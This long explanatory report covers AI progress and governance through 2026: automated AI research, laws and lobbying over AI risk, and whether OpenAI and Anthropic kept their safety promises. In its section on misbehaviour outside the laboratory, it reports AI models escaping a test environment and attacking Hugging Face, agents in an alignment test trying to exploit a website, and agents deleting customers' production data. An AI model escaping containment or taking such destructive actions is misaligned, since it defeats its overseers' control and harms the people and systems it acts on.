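Other work did not depend on better models. Governments did not need a pause to start screening biological orders, securing hospitals' computers, training regulators and developing ways to verify an international agreement. Yet they left much of this work undone during the three years that followed, and several of these tasks were still on Fist and Khan's list of preparations in 2026. A pause could have helped these slower institutions only if they had been willing to use it.

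### AI's growing share of AI research

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* published figures on how much AI research is done by AI. The most striking was that Claude "leads" 26 percent of Anthropic's AI R&D work (Campbell, 2026). Narayanan replied that this did not show an intelligence explosion was near, because a company can hand many tasks to AI without automating the whole process or making faster progress. The share of Anthropic's work at the highest level of automation was still 0%.

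According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small team from the non-profit METR looked for faster progress directly by reviewing Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace. It was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the speedup, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

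The doubling is far from certain. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks. Including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion properly. Fist and Khan note that an independent index from Epoch AI, a research group, showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, progress on the same index had sped up by about 90% in April 2024, which was well before AI led much research.

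Even a real acceleration in AI progress might not be self-reinforcing. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, summarises work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who report that each unit of progress has cost more than the last and that new ideas are probably getting harder to find. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that friction will keep progress closer to linear than exponential. By contrast, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

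METR's separate review of Anthropic's August risk report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), gives some support to both camps. The reviewers agreed that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but they also thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

### Misbehaviour outside the laboratory

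Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in September 2025 that controlling AI without fully aligning it did not seem "particularly hard". Less than a year later, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute reported similar but less serious incidents. In October 2026, AI agents in an outside company's alignment test tried to exploit flaws in Epoch AI's website, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Commercial agents also cause problems, and Narayanan says the risk of their deleting customers' production data is one reason companies have become more cautious.

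Better monitoring might have stopped these incidents, so they do not prove that control is impossible. But they weaken an argument that relies on companies following ordinary safety practices, because some of the best-funded developers failed to contain their own models. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

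### Whether to slow self-improvement

Fist and Khan examined whether governments should slow the automation of AI research. They accept that AI is quickly improving at the necessary skills, though the evidence is clearer for programming than for deciding which experiments to run. In one experiment on an open AI safety problem, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers improved it by 23% in a similar amount of time, five to seven days. In a simple forecast, METR projected that AI would automate more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. Shortages of computing power or data could still keep progress at its present rate.

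If research did speed up greatly, defenders would have less time to prepare for each new capability and humans would oversee less of the work. A company could also gain great power by internally using models far more advanced than any the public had. Fist and Khan consider these dangers plausible but hard to measure, so they do not recommend slowing down yet. They want the government to prepare by requiring more transparency, building expertise and developing verification technology. They also want it to set thresholds for the riskiest kinds of automated research and encourage companies that reach them to move staff and chips to safety research and useful products.

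This plan would keep many of the benefits that a general slowdown would sacrifice, and it guards against a crude ban passed in a panic. However, it also aims to extend America's lead in AI, and a reader objected that this could mean speeding up the same research the plan might later restrict. The thresholds would also be hard to enforce if companies could redact the evidence that they had crossed them. *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026) reports that RAND, a US research institute, likewise advises spending money now to keep options open.

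Narayanan has moved closer to this position than his reputation as a sceptic suggests. He still thinks obstacles outside the laboratory would stop self-improvement from quickly producing superintelligence. But he wants humans to stay involved at enough points to oversee the process, and calls a fully closed loop "a much more important and tractable target for regulation" than superintelligence or computing thresholds.

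### How the sceptics' predictions have fared

The prediction of slow economic change has held up best. Narayanan observed in July 2026 that there were more radiologists than a decade earlier, when Hinton predicted that AI would soon replace them, and that employment of translators had stayed roughly stable. In November, Epoch AI tested six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee. Spending on AI is nevertheless growing very quickly. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that leading AI companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026.

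Predictions that AI would stop improving have failed. Brookings wrote in July 2025 that language models showed no sign of their earlier exponential progress. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, notes that superforecasters in 2022 gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI achieved that score in July 2025. In November 2026 a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Narayanan and Kapoor never predicted that capabilities would stop improving, so these results do not count against their central argument.

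Their predictions about AI research were less successful. In 2025 they wrote that the field was "nowhere close" to recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI could reproduce about 20% of the research results in one test in 2024 and nearly all of them 15 months later. Narayanan expects AI to keep doing best where answers are easy to check, which fits its success in mathematics. But the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Smith quotes, argues that much AI research is also easy to check.

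The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the idea that AI progress has strict speed limits. Slow adoption elsewhere does little to restrain an AI company, which can use a new model in its own research as soon as it works. Williams, who is sympathetic to the sceptics, thinks their best arguments show at most that the changes will be slower and smaller than others expect. Narayanan and Kapoor conceded in 2025 that they were more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement arrived, and the leading companies are now trying to achieve it.

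## The view that governments are the obstacle, and the laws that followed the warnings

Leaders of AI companies have been asking for regulation since 2023, yet Congress had not passed a law on catastrophic risks from AI by the November 2026 elections. Some people conclude that politicians are the main obstacle. No company can inspect its rivals or order them to stop, so a developer that wants everyone to be more careful needs a government to act. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described the industry's September warnings as running into "political intransigence in Washington".

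But AI companies and their investors also pay lobbyists and fund election campaigns, and some developers that supported rules in general opposed a particular bill when it was close to passing. So how much blame governments deserve depends on what companies asked for in each case and who removed it from the bill.

### Why legislatures might fail to act

The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a safety rule would cost five AI developers $200 million each and be worth $10 to each of 340 million Americans. The country would gain $3.4 billion for a cost of $1 billion. Each developer would still be willing to spend several million dollars to stop the rule, while hardly anyone would write a letter for a benefit worth $10. A rule that prevents a disaster is especially hard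 to campaign for, because nobody can identify the people it saved.

Data centres are different because their burden falls on particular towns, whose residents worry about electricity bills and water. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in November 2026. Olson's theory fits this well, but it does not explain why some AI money goes to candidates who want stricter rules.

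Simon Chesterman, a legal scholar at the National University of Singapore, argued more broadly in Just Security, while the EU's AI Act was still a draft, that those with the most leverage over AI had the least interest in regulating it, and that little leverage was left to those who most wanted regulation. He observed that companies had taken over AI research as well as products. In 2022, industry released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford University tracked. Most governments feared that strict rules would drive innovation abroad, and international bodies were as bad at coordinating on AI as they had been on climate change.

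He expected the EU and China to be exceptions, because they were large or single-minded enough to impose tough controls. He thought the United States acted decisively only when it saw AI as an arms race, as when it restricted sales of advanced chips to China. Later events mostly support his view, but his account barely covers US states. California has a lot of leverage, since many of the leading developers are based there and none would want to give up customers in the state.

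### Money on both sides

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. They had spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. Some older companies spent more. Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). In the first half of the year, Google spent about $6.5 million, Anthropic $3.53 million and OpenAI $2.22 million, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*.

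These totals do not show what the lobbyists wanted. US companies have to disclose which issues they lobbied on, but not which side they took. Anthropic has lobbied for some rules that would bind it.

Campaign money is easier to interpret, because two networks of super PACs openly disagree. A super PAC is a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, at $25 million each, along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, according to Stan. Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, has significant backing from Anthropic. Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money to a super PAC that favours regulation, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), *Anthropic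 CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*.

PaidForPolitics' *AI & data centers* uses official filings up to 11 November 2026 to show that groups that want lighter regulation spent $36.0 million for and against candidates, while groups that want stronger regulation spent $26.8 million. About 43% of this money therefore came from supporters of stronger regulation, although Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a non-profit that campaigns for secure AI, told POGO that "all of the money" was on the side of no regulation.

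Other totals are higher because they count different things. Stan cites a tracker that puts AI super PACs' spending at $79 million across 68 seats. The tracker seems to cover more groups than PaidForPolitics does, since Stan reports $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Senate candidate in South Carolina, while PaidForPolitics found only $2.3 million. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million, but this is what AI companies, executives and investors had donated by September, whether or not the groups had spent it. The total also combines donations from opposing sides.

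The most expensive contest was the June primary for a House seat in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million in his favour. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. In November, Graham lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that in competitive races most of the money from AI and cryptocurrency groups went to losing candidates. By October, even Altman had said that AI money in politics was not working.

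The money may still have influenced legislators. White argues that cryptocurrency groups owe much of their power in Congress to lawmakers' fear of them, and a state legislator who saw $8 million spent against Bores could reasonably hesitate to sponsor an AI bill. However, that fear should fade if the groups keep losing.

### The 2023 executive order

President Joe Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 imposed the first binding federal duties on frontier developers. Any company using more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model had to tell the government about the training, its protections against theft of the model, and its safety test results. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets presidents demand information from industry. The order did not require companies to pass the tests, and it gave officials no new power to block a release.

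President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than 15 months after it was issued. A president can cancel a predecessor's order without asking Congress. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule for regular reports but had not finished it. The government's AI Safety Institute continued under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and tests models that companies agree to provide.

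### California's SB 1047

In 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, which would have gone much further. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed a written safety plan, protection against theft and a way to shut the model down completely. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack. It would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year.

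OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, as did Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm that Andreessen and Horowitz founded. OpenAI is the clearest case of a company calling for regulation and then fighting a specific bill. In 2023 Altman had requested federal licensing, which would have been stricter than anything in SB 1047. In August 2024 OpenAI argued that the federal government, not California, should set the rules. A company has good reasons to prefer one set of rules to fifty, but Congress had no comparable bill close to passing, so in practice opposing the state bill meant having no such law for the time being.

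Anthropic asked for amendments to the bill. Legislators dropped a proposed new regulator and limited the attorney general's power to sue a developer before any harm had happened. Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though it was not certain of this. Hinton, Bengio, Musk and more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies supported the bill, while some of those companies lobbied against it.

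Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in risky settings. The first objection is partly right, because developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with the same amount of computing. But that is a reason to extend the law to other models while still covering the largest ones.

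### The narrower laws that passed

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, to report serious incidents to the state, and to protect employees who disclose dangers. Anthropic endorsed the bill shortly before it passed. SB 53 omitted the vetoed bill's ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, its shutdown requirement, and its yearly audits.

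New York's RAISE Act lost some of its strength after the legislature passed it. The version lawmakers approved in June 2025 prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. The changes removed the prohibition and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, but added an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

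| | SB 1047 (vetoed, 2024) | SB 53 (signed, 2025) | RAISE Act (as signed, 2025) | Warner's Senate bill (blocked, 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Outside check | Yearly independent audit | None | No audit, but a new oversight office | Federal board sees models 45 days before release |
| Limit on release | No release at unreasonable risk | None | None | Enforceable technical standards |
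| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 30 days, or 72 hours for an imminent national security threat |

SB 53 also caps fines at $1 million per violation, which is about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. A fine that small would not deter a company from releasing a valuable model. The law mainly makes it illegal for a company to break its own promises without saying so. The company can still weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and explains why.

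### Attempts to override the states

Federal law can override state laws on the same matter, which is called preemption. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a provision that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, while putting almost nothing in place of those laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

Trump tried another approach in December 2025, with an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that had them. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the industry still wanted Congress to act. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) identifies blocking state rules as a main aim of the super PACs backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI figures.

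By September 2026, Senate negotiators had drafted a bill that would override state AI laws but also give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. That would be a good trade for safety, since no state law can block a model, but a bad one if negotiators dropped the federal powers and kept the preemption.

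### Amodei's call for mandatory testing

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei asked for rules much like the ones that had failed in California. Developers would have to let a qualified third party test any model above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If the tests revealed unacceptable risks, the government could block or reverse the release. Companies would also have to protect their models from theft and promptly report incidents.

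He compares this to how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. The testers could be government employees, or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. The power to block would cover only those four dangers, to stop officials from punishing companies they dislike. Amodei adds that the most powerful systems may eventually need stricter controls, more like those on nuclear materials.

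Amodei also explains why Anthropic had previously campaigned only for transparency, supporting SB 53, the RAISE Act and an Illinois law, SB 315. He thought a detailed law in 2023 or 2024 might well have missed the real risks, and he wanted to get better evidence from disclosure first. He changed his mind because of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose skill at finding security flaws convinced him that the risks had arrived.

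This is a reasonable defence of starting with transparency, but the approach is slow. Amodei himself worries that governments' early actions are at least a year behind the technology, and Congress can take several years to pass a law. SB 1047 would have put auditors and safety plans in place before Mythos existed, even if some details had needed correcting.

### The Senate in September 2026

After the warnings of early September, several senators tried to act quickly. Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills. The Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed their leaders for a vote on one of them, according to Solender (2026) in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reported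 that some House Democrats wanted to postpone the pre-election recess until AI safeguards had passed.

The most serious negotiations were between Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. According to *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026), OpenAI was the most supportive of these talks, even though its president was a leading donor to the campaign for light regulation. The senators disagreed about how far the bill should go. By 29 September the talks had stalled, and Cruz said in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election.

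That same day the Democrat Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass his own bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that skips debate but fails if one senator objects. The bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Cruz objected. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that he thought the bill gave the board and the department too much authority and wanted a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal standards to deal with the patchwork of state laws, and said the country was in an economic and ideological race with China.

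The China argument can be made against almost any rule, but it is a stronger objection to a pause than to testing. Suppose American developers are six months ahead and Warner's bill delays every release by the full 45 days. Their lead in released models would shrink to about four and a half months. It would not keep shrinking with each release, because a developer can train its next model while the board examines the last one. The bill's security controls could even protect the lead, since a rival that stole a model would catch up at once. A long halt to training would be much riskier if China carried on.

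A failed request for unanimous consent does not show that most senators opposed the bill. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reported that the Senate had also blocked a Republican bill earlier in the month, when John Kennedy asked for consent to advance his AI Emergency Button Act, a "kill switch" bill. But the leaders who controlled the timetable were in no hurry. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, promised "steady hands at the wheel" and did not commit to any legislation.

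Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the most drastic bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in the same month. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced development. The bill's main difficulty, as Reason's headline suggests, is that a definition broad enough to stop superintelligence early may cover products people already use. In November, Casar said a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement was a priority for the next Congress.

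The next Congress may be more willing to act. Democrats won control of both chambers in November, helped by anger over data centres, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026). Cruz would therefore lose his committee chair in January. A new law would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

### President Trump's shifting position

On 14 September 2026 Trump dismissed fears of AI destroying humanity as a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Two weeks later he had lunch at the White House with Amodei, Musk, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and other executives. When reporters asked why the country should trust the executives to regulate themselves, Trump replied, "Because they're outstanding people." The voluntary accord that came out of the meeting did, however, include a statement that it might "over time" make sense to turn its steps into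 law.

Trump then created an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", on 4 October. In early November, he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided that they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). Over two months, Trump stopped denying the danger and started saying that the government should manage it, but his opposition to strong binding rules hardly changed.

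The administration had nevertheless used existing powers to restrain a developer. By mid-July it had lifted export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models after the company added safeguards, according to a news video published with Baeza Garcia's article. A government with such powers can sometimes obtain better safety measures without a new law. Export controls are poorly suited to this, though, because they were designed to keep technology from foreigners, and officials can apply them to one company and not another.

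### The European Union

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act regulated particular uses of AI and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. OpenAI told EU officials in 2022 that its general-purpose systems should not automatically count as high-risk. After ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament pushed to regulate the models themselves. France, Germany and Italy resisted in November 2023, preferring codes of conduct to binding rules, partly to protect European start-ups.

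The final law, which came into force in August 2024, was a compromise. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it and publish a summary of the data used to train it. Models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, are presumed to pose a "systemic risk". Their providers must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Developers do not need permission to release a model, but the Commission can demand that they restrict or withdraw one that is too dangerous.

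These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A code of practice sets out one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still comply with the law and show that it does in some other way.

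In 2026 the EU postponed a different part of the Act, the strict duties for high-risk uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus moved their start from August 2026 to December 2027, and delayed the duties for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The same amendment banned apps that make fake nude images of people.

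Reports of the EU "delaying the AI Act" can therefore be misleading. The rules most relevant to catastrophe stayed in place, and the delay mainly affects people whom AI may already be treating unfairly. This counts against the idea that legislators neglect extreme risks because they are focused on present ones. It gives some support to the opposite complaint, that extreme risks draw attention away from present harms, but businesses' worries about compliance costs and unfinished technical standards are a more likely cause of the delay than talk of extinction.

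### The summits

The British government held the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The summit also led to the international scientific report that Bengio chairs, and Britain and the United States announced institutes to test advanced models. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, where companies made their promises about safety frameworks, governments agreed to link their new institutes in a network.

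Safety was no longer the main focus of later summits. France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit and used it to promote investment. The US vice-president, JD Vance, told the audience that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. Neither the United States nor Britain signed the final statement. India's AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, emphasised economic development and access to the technology.

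None of these meetings produced a binding rule or a body that could inspect developers. Chesterman had proposed an international AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear power and checks that they are not building weapons. He acknowledged that an AI agency would be harder to run than the nuclear one. The summits' most useful products were the scientific report and the testing institutes, which continued after politicians moved on to other themes.

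### Whether the warnings changed the law

The warnings clearly helped to change what politicians discuss. In 2021 the Commission proposed an AI law without rules for general-purpose models. Five years later, members of the US Congress had introduced at least 99 bills related to AI in a single Congress, and about half aimed to reduce AI's harms, according to figures quoted by POGO. Candidates on both sides of a $23 million primary fight wanted to be seen as serious about AI safety. ChatGPT, better models and several alarming incidents also contributed to the change.

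The warnings also influenced what the laws cover. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control, and the EU's code of practice lists loss of control as a risk that companies must assess. Few legislators would have written such clauses without years of argument from AI safety researchers.

The warnings had much less effect on what governments can do about a dangerous model. American lawmakers kept the requirements to publish plans and report accidents, which the leading developers were mostly willing to accept. They dropped independent audits in California and the ban on unreasonably dangerous releases in both California and New York. Only the EU passed a law that lets officials demand the withdrawal of a general-purpose model because of its risks.

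Governments were therefore an obstacle, but not always the first one. In 2024 California's legislature passed a strict bill, and several of the companies that had asked for regulation urged the governor to veto it. By September 2026 more of the industry was asking for binding rules, but Congress and the president were holding back. Two years of opposition from AI companies and their investors had made that easier by giving politicians ready-made arguments about China, a patchwork of state laws and lost innovation.

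## Whether companies keep safety promises that become expensive

Few binding laws are in place, so the public depends mainly on voluntary commitments, which are company promises that no law enforces. Only promises that are expensive to keep can provide evidence of what a company's leaders believe. If a company keeps such a promise, its leaders probably mean what they say about the danger, as people who see developers as trapped or careful would expect.

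Broken promises are harder to interpret. A company may have wanted only the publicity, or it may have found that a rival would overtake it if it kept its word. A company that broke a promise because of competition should still keep the promises that barely slow it down, and should commit to the others again once its rivals do. A company that wanted only publicity has no reason to do either once people stop watching.

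### OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a research team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. *Introducing Superalignment* said that such systems could arrive within the decade and might cause human extinction, and that nobody knew how to control them. OpenAI promised that, during the following four years, it would spend "20% of the compute we've secured to date" on the problem. Compute is computing power, mostly specialised chips. The announcement also invited researchers to apply for jobs, so the promise could help OpenAI recruit immediately, while the cost would be spread over four years.

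The team lasted ten months. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team's work, who all said it never received anything close to the promised amount. It got a much smaller share through the company's ordinary quarterly budget, and senior managers routinely turned down its requests for extra chips between budgets. According to Tech Brew, a 2026 New Yorker report put the team's share at around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

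Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who co-led the team, left OpenAI in May 2024. Leike wrote that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for computing power. OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other work. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former colleague, told Fortune (2024) that nearly half of the staff who worked on the safety of human-level AI had left by August. William Saunders (2024), another former OpenAI researcher, told a US Senate hearing that the team's leaders and many key researchers resigned "after struggling to get the resources they needed".

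OpenAI never told the team how to count the 20%, so it is hard to say whether the company broke its promise. One of Kahn's sources said it could mean 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or almost nothing for three years and the bulk in the fourth. The promise also covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and AI companies' supplies grow very quickly. The table shows what share of each year's supply the research would receive if OpenAI had 100 units in the first year and doubled its supply every year after that.

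| Year | Total supply | 20 units every year | 5 units every year | 1 unit a year, then 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| 2 | 200 | 10% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 400 | 5% | 1.25% | 0.25% |
| 4 | 800 | 2.5% | 0.6% | 2.1% |

On the last reading, a team that received 1% in its first year was still on schedule, and OpenAI could in theory still make up the difference before the four years end in July 2027. But few people who read the announcement in 2023 would have understood it that way, and OpenAI has closed the team, which it had called its "chief basic research bet" on the problem.

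Senator Brian Schatz and four other senators asked in a *Letter to OpenAI*, published by Schatz's office, what the company was doing to honour the pledge or, if it would not, what percentage it was actually spending. OpenAI replied that it would continue to allocate 20% of its computing resources to safety-related research over multiple years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024). Altman added that this meant "safety efforts across the entire company", according to NDTV's report on the reply.

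This answer is partly right, since the original announcement said OpenAI expected many teams to contribute, so the 20% was never for one team alone. But the announcement promised the computing power for aligning superintelligence, and described that work as additional to the company's existing work to make products like ChatGPT safe. If any safety work counts toward the 20%, OpenAI could meet much of the target with work it would have done anyway.

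Competition explains why OpenAI would not want to give up a fifth of its chips while rivals were catching up, but it is a poorer explanation for refusing small requests. If the team was receiving 1% or 2% of OpenAI's computing power, doubling its share would have taken only another 1% or 2%, which would hardly have put the company behind its rivals. Internal politics probably mattered too. Sutskever had voted to fire Altman in November 2023 and lost his influence when Altman returned. Five of Kahn's sources said the team's problems got worse after that, though another said the shortage of computing power had existed from the beginning.

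Outsiders learned of the shortage late, partly because OpenAI required departing staff to sign agreements that let it take back their shares if they criticised the company. Altman said he had not known about this provision and that the company had never used it. OpenAI later promised not to enforce such terms.

### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic's promise was more carefully written. Its Responsible Scaling Policy consisted of if-then commitments. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic would need stronger protections against misuse and theft. It called each set of protections an AI Safety Level (ASL) and numbered the levels from weakest to strongest. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, which required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful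 models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures.

Williams and Freund trace this commitment through every version until 2.2. Anthropic replaced it in version 3.0.

| Version | Date | What Anthropic said about pausing |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | It would pause training if its models outgrew its safeguards |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | It would not train or deploy models without adequate safeguards |
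| 2.1 and 2.2 | March and May 2025 | The same, with some supporting requirements narrowed |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | It would delay in two situations that depend on its competitors |
| 3.1 to 3.4 | April to July 2026 | The same, adding that it remained free to pause in other situations |

The earlier revisions left the pause in place but loosened some requirements around it. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models that needed the level below. In May 2025, the month it first switched on its ASL-3 protections, it decided that those protections did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sensibly explains in its changelog that a biological attack was more likely to come from many people tricking the model into helping them than from a few employees stealing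 it. Even so, a requirement constrains a company less if the company can adjust it just before it applies.

Anthropic gave several reasons for abandoning the pause commitment. It had expected to see clearly when a model crossed a threshold, but it could not tell from its tests whether a model was dangerous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, and a long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic also said that governments had moved slowly and cared more about competitiveness, and that some of the strongest protections might be impossible for one company to provide. RAND had described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies.

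The main argument in version 3.0 is that if one developer pauses alone, the least careful companies will set the pace. Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. So it withdrew the promise in anticipation, before having to stop development to honor it.

The higher safety levels were still largely undefined, so Anthropic could have kept the policy's wording and quietly made it meaningless by defining them to be easy to meet. The company says it considered this but decided it would betray the policy's purpose. Retreating openly is better than doing so secretly because it lets employees, customers and legislators respond.

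Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned it might do so if other developers did not accept similar limits. But he accepts that people easily got the impression of a company "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for this. A critic replied on the forum LessWrong that Anthropic's employees had never described the commitment as depending on other companies. The critic argued that the policy could have said so if the commitment had always been conditional, and that the change was therefore "massive".

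Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider any AI company's safety promises worthless. The critics have the stronger argument about the broken commitments. The public could not infer from Anthropic's right to amend its promises that it would do so when competitors carried on as usual, which was highly predictable. But it goes too far to call all such promises worthless, because Anthropic had built expensive protections to comply with the same policy a year earlier.

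### What happened when Anthropic reached a threshold

The revision mattered within nine months. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that doubles the speed of AI progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two did before. On 10 November 2026 the company told investors that it had met this threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had seen in current ones. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found the statement in an amended share prospectus but found no separate announcement on Anthropic's website.

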